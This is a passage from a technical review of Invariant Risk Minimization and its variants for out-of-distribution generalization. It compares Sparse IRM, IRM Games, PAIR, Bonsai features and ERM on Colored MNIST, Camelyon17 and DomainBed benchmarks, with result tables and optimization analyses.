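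The experiments nevertheless show a large effect. Sparse IRM's accuracy rose with network width, while ERM with the same kind of sparsity stayed below 24% accuracy on the 50,000-image version. The gain therefore depends on combining sparsity with the penalty.

Yoshida and Naganuma point out in work on IRM variants that higher accuracy does not show how invariant the features are. Zhou and colleagues tested for invariance by training a second network to predict an image's color from the learned features. This network was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50% of the time, which is chance, with Sparse IRM's. The IRMv1 classifier could have ignored the color information in its features, but its test accuracy suggests that it did not.

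They also trained ResNet-18 on two harder artificial tasks. ColoredObject places objects on colored backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a photograph, which is the invariant part, to a digit, which is the spurious part. The oracle trains on data without the spurious feature:

| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
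| Sparse IRM | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Oracle | 87.9% | 83.7% |

Sparse IRM nearly matched the oracle on ColoredObject but fell 20 points short of it on CifarMnist. Its lead over Bayesian IRM on ColoredObject may be inflated. The 78.1% that Zhou and colleagues report for Bayesian IRM is identical to the result in the Bayesian IRM paper, which describes 10% label noise, while their Sparse IRM paper describes 5%.

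In a 2025 retest by Du and Banerjee, the original Sparse IRM method beat IRMv1 by 4 points instead of 13. On their version of CifarMnist, it scored 57.3%, compared with 52.9% for IRMv1 and 44.9% for ERM. Their own method, which sets all but the largest weights in the last layer to zero after each training step, reached 62.4%. It added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for the original method. Both methods pruned only 12% of the weights they could.

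Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that sparsity works only by preventing memorization. If it did, the sparse network should have fitted the training data less closely than IRMv1. But on a ten-color version of Colored MNIST, the original Sparse IRM method had a training accuracy of 92.2%, against 70.8% for IRMv1, and a higher test accuracy, 65.2% against 58.9%. In the 2022 experiments on ten colors, the sparse network did fit the training data less closely, with a training accuracy of 78.4% against 83.5% for IRMv1 at the same width.

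### When fitting every example rules out invariance

Under the result of Lin and colleagues, an interpolating network could still be invariant by chance. Wald and colleagues prove that this is practically impossible in some settings. Their inputs are high-dimensional and combine a core signal, a spurious signal and random noise. The core signal has the same strength in every environment, while a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 sets the strength and sign of the spurious signal. The two training environments have different values of $\theta$.

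For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any method that separates the training data by more than a minimum margin, however small, will have a worst-case error of at least 50%, with at least 99% probability. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but no method can reliably tell it apart from the other classifiers that separate the data.

For example, when $\theta = 1$ in the first environment and $\theta = 0$ in the second, only the first environment's examples contain the spurious signal. Averaging the second environment's examples, with signs flipped for the negative class, gives a direction without that signal. But in many dimensions each example's noise is almost unrelated to the others', so to also fit the first environment's examples, the classifier must use their individual noise patterns. Giving these examples weight to do so brings in the spurious signal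 they share.

In simulations with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, IRMv1 and four other methods had better worst-case accuracy than ERM in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and their advantage faded. IRMv1's results became almost identical to ERM's.

To address this problem, Wald and colleagues impose invariance on data the model has not yet fitted. They use half the data to train a classifier for each of two environments, then use the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorize the examples. In the same simulations, this approach remained robust in high dimensions. The proof covers only linear classifiers and particular signal strengths, so it does not show that every interpolating network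 must fail.

### Failures without memorization

To find where a model's error comes from, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error on unseen environments into four parts:

- **Underfitting:** the model makes errors even in its training environments.
- **Inseparable features:** no linear classifier on the learned features works well in the unseen environments, even one fitted to their labels.
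- **Misalignment:** such classifiers exist for the unseen environments, but no single classifier works in both the old and the new ones.
- **A classifier that is not invariant:** a shared classifier exists, but training chose a different one.

Each part is the error added at that step, so the four add up to the total. Measuring them requires labels from the unseen environments, so the method can be used to diagnose failures but not to train a model. Memorization can lead to several of these failures, so it is not a separate category.

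On Camelyon17, a collection of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, the largest source of error for models that performed well was features that did not separate the classes, which a better last layer cannot fix. On a colored digit task with new colors in each environment (not the 2019 version), the features usually separated the digits, but the classifier did not carry over to unseen colors, where the error was usually above 80%.

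In another experiment on Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, kept its features fixed, and trained only a linear classifier. The classifier has far fewer weights than there are images, so it is unlikely to memorize the whole training set. ERM's error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM's error was 8.1%, although a linear classifier on the same features could reach about 6.2%. IRM failed to find that better classifier even though the features were good and memorization was hard. ERM without weight decay reached 7.0%, but they ran IRM only with weight decay, so the comparison does not show how well IRM could have done.

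*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* also blames overfitting, but to a few similar environments rather than to individual examples. If a spurious feature gives a low loss in all of them, the IRMv1 penalty stays small even with unlimited data. The paper proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments, much as REx does with risk. Sparsity or a posterior over classifiers would not make up for the lack of variety among environments.

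### Small models and pretrained models

Some practitioners avoid the problem by using a small model. *RELand* (2023), which estimates landmine risk, uses a compact network for this reason. The width experiment supports using a smaller network only up to a point, since IRMv1 did worse with 64 units than with 160.

There is little evidence on large pretrained models. Zhou and colleagues left language models to future work. Du and Banerjee suggested applying their last-layer method to pretrained models but tested it only on ResNet-18 and a small network. The linear result helps predict when memorization is likely to be a problem. A classifier on 2,000 fixed features can typically fit any labels for 1,000 examples, but not for 100,000. Fine-tuning the whole model makes memorization possible on much larger datasets.

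The risk is therefore greatest when a pretrained model learns a task from only a few examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and also use a Bayesian method. They note that few methods beat ERM on new distributions even with plenty of training data, so a shortage of examples cannot be the only obstacle.

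## Penalty strength, starting features and the difficulty of training

Even when a network does not memorize its data, gradient descent may fail to reach the invariant predictor. A network that outputs zero for every image has no IRMv1 penalty, and a large λ can hold training near this useless solution. With a small λ, training ends close to ERM's solution. Researchers have tried to fix this with ERM pretraining, richer starting features, smaller batches and new versions of the objective. Several of these changes helped on Colored MNIST, but the settings were often chosen using test data. In a comparison on hospital images, where no test data was used for tuning, richer features helped a great deal, and adding the IRM penalty gave no further improvement.

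### The barrier around the zero predictor

Like Example 1, Colored MNIST has a barrier between the zero predictor and the invariant one. Take a predictor that uses only shape and outputs $t$ for one group of digits and $-t$ for the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, so the best $t$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

$$t\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} - 0.75\right)$$

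which is zero at $t = 0$ and at $t = 1.10$, but not in between. These values follow from the task's probabilities and do not come from a paper:

| Output $t$ | Risk | Penalty | Penalty times 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.0041 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 0.571 | 0.0023 | 23 |
| 1.10 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, moving the output $t$ from zero to the right answer lowers the risk by only 0.13, but on the way the weighted penalty rises to about 41 in each environment. Until $t$ reaches about 0.52, increasing it lowers the risk but raises the penalty. The gradients of the risk and the weighted penalty cancel when $t$ is about 0.0002.

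A smaller λ does not solve the problem. The barrier exists whenever λ exceeds about 16, while the shape-only predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's predictor only when λ exceeds about 62. Any λ large enough to favor the right predictor therefore also creates the barrier. A network can take other routes around the barrier, so this calculation doesn't prove that training must get stuck.

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) analyzed the problem for a regression with one invariant and one spurious feature. With two environments, four predictors have zero penalty: the invariant one, the zero predictor and two that use the spurious feature. All four are local optima of the constrained problem. With a penalty weight of 50,000, the result depended on the starting point, and most runs did not reach the invariant predictor.

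They also found that networks trained with IRMv1 could collapse to nearly the zero predictor. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a risk of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as always outputting zero. Its accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in the test, so the signs of its tiny outputs still mostly followed color. This collapse was common even when the penalty was applied only late in training.

### How long to pretrain with ERM

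Starting with ERM, as the 2019 experiment did, moves the network away from zero. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou tested how much the length of the ERM phase matters. They trained nine methods on Colored MNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ERM, with five penalty weights for each method.

Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy from a random start, close to chance, and 68.9% with the best pretraining length. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of pretraining length "essentially unpredictable", and too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. In the two-bit model, the path from ERM's solution to the invariant one often runs uphill or along a narrow valley.

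In another experiment, to start from a good solution, they trained a network on images without color. They then continued training it on the colored images with six different methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy drifted from its starting value as training pushed the network toward using color. Penalties that were too strong for training from a random start were therefore still too weak, as in Example 1, to preserve a good solution.

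### Richer starting features

On Colored MNIST, ERM pretraining mainly teaches the network to use color. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, that collects a wider range of features before IRM begins:

1. Train a network on the pooled data.
2. Separate the training images that it classifies correctly from those that it gets wrong. Train a new network to minimize the larger of the two groups' losses. Copying the first network would leave a high loss on its mistakes, so the new network has to find other features.
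3. Train one network to reproduce the predictions of both earlier networks, using a separate linear last layer for each. Its shared features must then support both sets of predictions.

IRM can start from these features and adjust them, or keep them frozen and train only the last layer. These are the test accuracies on Colored MNIST, where a network that never saw color reached 72.1%:

| Method | Random start | ERM start | Bonsai start | Bonsai, frozen |
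|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |

With IRMv1, the frozen features scored only one point higher than the best ERM start, and the adjustable ones scored about two points lower. IGA gained 19 points. The features also removed the need to guess a pretraining length. Zhang and colleagues still used the test set to choose the penalty weight and, in the ERM column, the pretraining length. They note that this favors the ERM start, which depends most on that choice.

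### Adjusting the weights during training

A fixed λ has to be very large to enforce the IRM constraint closely. The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard tool for constrained optimization, can enforce it with a moderate weight. Let $g_e$ be the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty for environment $e$. Huh and Baidya minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e} R^e + \mu\sum_{e} g_e^2 + \sum_{e} \kappa_e g_e$$

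Each multiplier $\kappa_e$ starts at zero and accumulates the remaining violation after every step, so the correction for a persistent violation grows even if $\mu$ is only about 10. At such weights, the barrier around zero is low.

They compared the two forms of IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, on a version with 10% label noise instead of 25%, and on images made of two overlapping wave patterns, one invariant and one spurious. The test accuracies were:

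| Method | Colored MNIST | Less label noise | Wave patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| IRMv1, plain penalty | 23% | 52% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| Oracle | 74% | 94% | 86% |

The new optimizer made a large difference on all three tasks, but it cannot correct the objective. In the version with less label noise, IRMv1 almost matched the oracle's accuracy, but its risk rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in testing, compared with 0.24 for the oracle. The IRMv1 model's confidence still depended on color, as in the two-bit model.

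Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, requires the average product of output and label to be the same in every environment. The zero predictor also meets this condition, but in their regression training does not get stuck there, because the predictors that satisfy the condition form a straight line along which the risk falls steadily to the invariant predictor. In the version with less label noise, MRI had a test risk of 0.29 and an accuracy of 90%. Its drawback is that it requires a stronger assumption, that the label proportions and the distribution of the invariant features do not change between environments.

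Chen and colleagues, in their work on Pareto IRM, treat the training loss and the penalties as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without worsening another. A fixed λ cannot reach every such solution. Suppose three predictors have these invented values:

| Predictor | Risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 |

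All three are Pareto optimal. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if λ exceeds 1.25, and a lower one than C only if λ is below 0.8, so B does not minimize the sum for any value of λ.

PAIR trains with ERM first. It then optimizes three objectives, the training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty, and recalculates their weights at every step. The user chooses a preference for each objective, by default 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$, and PAIR looks for a solution at which the objectives, multiplied by these preferences, are equal. The results were less sensitive to the preferences than to fixed penalty weights.

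On Colored MNIST, PAIR reached 69.2%, compared with 68.6% for V-REx, 67.3% for IRMv1 and 65.8% for a fixed weighting of the same three objectives. In Kamath and colleagues' second setting, it reached 83.7%, also less than one point above V-REx alone. Both leads over V-REx are about the size of the variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAIR on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark built from field data. PAIR beat IRMv1 on all six and ERM on four. Its average rank among nine methods was 2.2, compared with 4.5 for ERM and 7.7 for IRMv1.

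### Smaller batches and 19 test environments

Training was difficult partly because most papers had copied a setting from 2019, using all the Colored MNIST images at every step. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares this with batches of about 1,000 images. Random variation between small batches can help an optimizer escape poor local solutions. It also adds noise to the penalty estimate, but the benefit outweighed this in these experiments.

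The comparison uses 19 test environments, with color error rates from 5% to 95%. A rule that uses only color would average 50% over them, with a gap of 90 points between its best and worst results. These are the results for ERM and for three methods trained both ways. IRMv0 is a variant that penalizes the gradient of the whole classifier instead of a single multiplier, and IRM Games gives each environment its own classifier:

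| Method | Average, all images | Gap | Average, small batches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 | – | – |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4% | 4.7 | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| IRM Games | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |

All seven IRM variants in the study improved when trained with small batches instead of very large ones, by 1.4 points on average. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training added between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Small batches also narrowed the spread of the seven averages from 2.5 points to 1.1. Some of the apparent progress between variants may therefore have come from differences in how well they trained with very large batches.

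IRM Games beat IRMv1 in the usual test environment, where color indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, but did worse than IRMv1 in test environments where that rate was below 40%.

On less artificial images, the differences were small. On recognizing smiles in celebrity portraits where smiling correlated with hair color, ERM scored 72.4% and IRMv1 72.5%. ERM was one point ahead of IRMv1 on PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and half a point ahead on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.

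The paper's own method, BLOC-IRM, fits a classifier in each environment, averages the classifiers, and penalizes the average if it is not optimal in every environment. It beat ERM by 1.0 point on the portraits and by 0.4 points on each of the other two datasets. Differences in tuning could easily produce gains of that size.

### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removed the penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of their outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. The game reaches an equilibrium when no change to a single classifier can lower the risk in that classifier's environment.

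The predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant ones, provided that adding or rescaling allowed classifiers always gives another allowed classifier. With two environments, the average is $(w_1 + w_2)/2$. Changing the first classifier to $2u - w_2$ makes the average equal to $u$, for any allowed classifier $u$. So if no change to the first classifier lowers the first environment's risk, the average is optimal for that environment. The same argument applies to the second. The result also covers nonlinear classifiers, whereas IRMv1 checks only linear ones.

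The theorem does not guarantee that the game reaches an equilibrium, and in some cases no equilibrium exists. One version applies the classifiers directly to the raw image. On Colored MNIST, color is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, so no single unrestricted classifier on the whole image is optimal in both.

On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, training accuracy swung between 88%, when the model relied heavily on color, and 75%, when it hardly used color. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule works only if the user knows that the model with lower training accuracy is the better one.

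They also tested a version that learns the representation. These are the test accuracies, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Dataset | IRM | Game on raw images | Game with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% |
| Colored clothing | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% |
| Colored shapes | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% |
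| Clothing with noise patches | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% |

The game had a higher average than IRM on only one of the four datasets, though its results varied much less between runs. Low variation is not always a good sign, because the version with learned features scored almost exactly at chance on the colored shapes.

### Total variation

The total variation of a function measures how much it changes over its whole domain, and engineers use it to remove noise from images without blurring the edges. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, prove that the IRMv1 penalty is a squared form of total variation. The proof assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. They then replace the average of the squared gradients with the square of their average size:

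$$\mathbb{E}\left[|\nabla_w R|^2\right] \quad \text{becomes} \quad \left(\mathbb{E}\left[|\nabla_w R|\right]\right)^2$$

If the gradients in two environments are 0 and 2, the old penalty is 2 and the new one is 1. If both gradients are 1, both penalties are 1. The new form therefore gives less weight to a single environment with a large gradient. But both forms are zero for the same predictors, so the new one still allows the zero predictor and predictors that exploit the linear check.

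Lai and Wang also ask when their objective is equivalent to minimizing the OOD risk. They prove that λ must be allowed to vary with the representation. For each $\Phi$, some λ makes the penalty equal to the gap between the average risk and the worst risk over all environments, but calculating that λ directly would require knowing the worst risk, which is unknown. They also prove that the training environments must include every environment that could occur, at least after they are extended mathematically, for example by combining them as REx does. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for environments that the training set cannot represent. Lai and Wang leave designing a varying λ to future work.

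These are their test results on three tasks with known environments:

| Task and measure | ERM | IRM | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 0.441 | 0.817 | 0.442 |
| Income, accuracy | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Smiling faces, accuracy | 64.0% | 82.5% | 83.5% |

The new form beat IRM on all three tasks, but it only matched ERM on house prices and beat it by about one point on income. Its 19-point gain over ERM on smiling faces is hard to trust, because some of the ERM runs probably failed to train properly. ERM should fit its training data at least as well as IRM does, but its training accuracy was only 63.8%, compared with 85.6% for IRM, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points.

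### Gains without test data

Choosing settings without test data removes most of IRMv1's advantage on Colored MNIST. When Chen and colleagues selected networks by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRMv1 scored 9.9% in the reversed environment and ERM scored 10.0%, about the same as a classifier that uses only color. A selection rule that also used the penalties raised IRMv1 to 24.2%, still far below chance.

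On camera-trap pictures from four locations, the same rule raised IRMv1's accuracy at the worst location from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowered its average accuracy from 44.9% to 41.1%. ERM, selected by accuracy alone, did better on both measures, with 39.7% at the worst location and 46.4% on average.

The benefit of richer features held up better. Zhang and colleagues applied Bonsai to Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from five hospitals, and chose the settings using only held-out images from the three training hospitals. These are the accuracies on the test hospital over five runs:

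| Starting features | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.6 ± 9.8% | 68.6 ± 6.8% |
| Bonsai | 72.8 ± 3.2% | 71.6 ± 4.2% |
| Bonsai, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6% | 78.0 ± 2.1% |

The frozen features added 12 points to ERM and 9 to IRMv1, and the results varied much less between runs. With the same features, IRMv1 was no better than ERM. Tuning on a fourth hospital changed little, giving 78.6% for ERM and 79.1% for IRMv1. Using three feature-finding rounds instead of two had a larger effect, lowering both methods to about 73%.

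## DomainBed: IRM and ERM under equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared IRM with ERM and twelve other methods, all tuned in the same way. Both authors had also co-written the 2019 IRM paper. Across seven image datasets, IRM's average accuracy was slightly below ERM's, and no method clearly beat ERM. IRM did much better than ERM only on Colored MNIST, and only when its settings were chosen using test data. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, including that these datasets rarely contain the kind of change that IRM addresses.

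### Seven datasets and 58,000 models

The software for the comparison, DomainBed, includes these datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | How often color agrees with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | The angle of the digits |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | The photo collection |
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, art, cartoons or sketches |
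| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | The style of the picture |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | The location of the camera trap |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | The style, from photographs to quick drawings |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total. They used a small convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets. For the others, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on randomly cropped and recolored images.

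### Three rules for choosing a model

A search with 20 draws produces 20 candidate networks, and someone has to choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the method, because it always relies on an assumption about the test data. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation selects the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
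- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra networks, each without one of the training domains, and measures their accuracy on the missing domain. The settings with the best average are then used for a final network trained on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from the same larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, uses held-out images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark, since nobody has such images for a truly new domain. To limit its advantage, they considered only the last checkpoint of each run.

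Both model-selection rules that avoid test data suit IRM poorly. Training-domain validation favors any correlation that holds in the training domains, including spurious ones. Leave-one-domain-out validation selects for average performance, whereas IRM is designed to improve worst-case performance. It also leaves fewer domains for training. If a dataset has three domains, holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one, and the IRM penalty cannot separate stable features from unstable ones in a single domain.

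### Results on each dataset

These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | ERM, training domains | IRM, training domains | ERM, leave one out | IRM, leave one out | ERM, test domain | IRM, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
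| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

IRM's average was 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than ERM's under every rule. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet. Without it, IRM would have trailed by only about a quarter of a point under training-domain validation. IRM's small leads on VLCS and Terra Incognita under that rule are probably noise, since it trailed on both under the other two.

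On DomainNet, IRM did worse with test-domain validation than with training-domain validation, although access to test data should help. This is probably because test-domain validation was restricted to the last checkpoint, while the other rules allowed an earlier one, from before the penalty had harmed the model as much.

### Colored MNIST depends on the rule

The Colored MNIST average combines two easy tests with a hard one. The columns show how often color agrees with the label in the hidden domain:

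| Rule | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | ERM | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% |
| Training domains | IRM | 72.5% | 73.3% | 10.2% |
| Leave one out | ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% |
| Leave one out | IRM | 46.7% | 51.2% | 23.1% |
| Test domain | ERM | 71.8% | 72.9% | 28.7% |
| Test domain | IRM | 72.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |

When the 90% domain is hidden, color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. Color is therefore almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, so ERM learns shape instead. Only the last column repeats the 2019 test.

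With training-domain validation, IRM scored 10.2% on that test, about the same as a predictor that uses only color. The search included strong penalties, drawing $\lambda$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000. About half the draws therefore exceeded 62, the threshold above which the shape-only predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's predictor. But training-domain validation rejects the networks that would do well on the test, because a network that follows color is right on about 85% of the validation images, while one that follows shape cannot exceed 75%.

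IRM scored 23.1% under leave-one-domain-out validation, but its gain may have come from a single network that did no better than guessing. The standard error is 10.7 points, which is what two repetitions at about 10% and one at about 49% would give.

With test-domain validation, IRM led ERM by 30 points, compared with 50 in 2019. The lead shrank partly because ERM also benefited from tuning on test data this time.

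*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) points out that an average over domains hides such failures, and tests the methods with a fourth domain added. Their worst results stayed far below their median when color usually agreed with the label in the new domain, but came much closer to it when color usually disagreed. Adding a domain with the reversed correlation helped ordinary methods in the case that IRM was supposed to solve.

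### Why so many methods tie with ERM

CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains, had the best average under training-domain validation, at 67.5%, 0.9 points above ERM. Its lead was 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%), which contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any validation rule. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though a test with three repetitions can easily miss a small one.

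One reason for the ties is that a method with an adjustable penalty trains much like ERM when the penalty is small. For IRM, this happens when $\lambda$ is 1 or less. Each random draw has a one-in-six chance of such a value, so a search with 20 draws includes at least one about 97% of the time. If ERM does best on the validation data, the search can select a network trained with almost no penalty. A tie with ERM is then weak evidence about the effect of a strong penalty.

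IRM still scored seven points below ERM on DomainNet. On average, only about three of its 20 draws have a $\lambda$ of 1 or less, and those draws also need a suitable learning rate and batch size. ERM has no penalty to tune, so all 20 of its draws search only the other settings. V-REx, which has the same search range for its penalty weight, scored 33.6% on DomainNet, almost the same as IRM.

The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of training method. On the five datasets of real images, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, while the extra data augmentation added 0.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet largely determines how well a network does on new domains. Differences in implementation can also be mistaken for progress. A method called RSC had a published accuracy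 of 87.8% on PACS but reached 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested and say that better implementations might beat ERM. They also question how realistic the datasets are. For example, someone who wanted to classify cartoons could easily collect a few labeled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tests.

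### ERM may already learn good enough features

A network trained with ERM could fail in a new domain because its features are bad, or because its last layer uses good features badly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, separated these two causes on DomainBed datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on images from all domains, including the test domain. They call this cheating and use it only to measure how good the features are.

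The retrained last layer beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the domains, though on a few domains it fell about five points short. The features therefore contained most of the information needed for the new domain. The same procedure did not work reliably on ImageNet-pretrained features that had not gone through ERM training on the task.

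This result gives IRM a second chance, since it suggests using the penalty only to choose a linear classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested that on frozen ERM features, without cheating. They included a version of ERM that gives less weight to larger domains. Their own method, domain-adjusted regression, rescales each domain's features to a common mean and covariance before fitting a single classifier. Averaging their results over the test domains gives:

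| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Reweighted ERM | Domain-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

IRM's seven-point deficit on DomainNet became a gain of about two points, so its poor result in DomainBed probably came from the difficulty of training a whole network with the penalty. But reweighted ERM did equally well without an invariance penalty. IRM's objective, like reweighted ERM's, gives every domain the same weight, so this weighting may explain IRM's entire gain.

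Good features are not a given on every dataset. On the lymph-node images in Camelyon17, Bonsai's richer features improved both ERM and IRM.

### When ERM and IRM should agree

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ask how much data each method needs, and find that it depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between domains but the label has the same distribution given the whole input. ERM and IRM then have the same solution when data are unlimited. Suppose a method chooses among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate predictors and the loss never exceeds $L$. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough for ERM to have

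$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. The number for IRM has a 4 in place of the 2, provided that there are also enough examples to estimate the penalty. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that is only 4% more data. These are sufficient numbers, so one method could still do better in practice, but the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

IRM and ERM reach different solutions when the input contains effects of the label, as in Example 1, or features that share a hidden cause with the label. ERM then stays biased no matter how much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's weights come within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right ones with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The proof also assumes a stronger form of linear general position, which requires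 many environments. For polynomial models of degree $p$ with $n$ inputs, the number grows like $n^p$.

They tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, all with a color correlation that reverses in the test. In the covariate-shift version, the labels are correct and the correlation comes only from which pictures enter the dataset. In the confounded version, the random event that flips a label also influences the color. The third version is the original, and the last mixes it with the confounded one. These are the test errors:

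| Version | ERM, 10,000 images | IRM, 10,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 15.8% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Confounded | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Original | 74.7% | 60.4% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Mixed | 62.1% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

The results fit the theory. With 5,000 images or fewer, IRM led ERM by less than one point on the original version and had no consistent lead on the other three. Choe and colleagues also found IRMv1 slightly behind ERM on data without label noise, which have the same distribution as the covariate-shift data.

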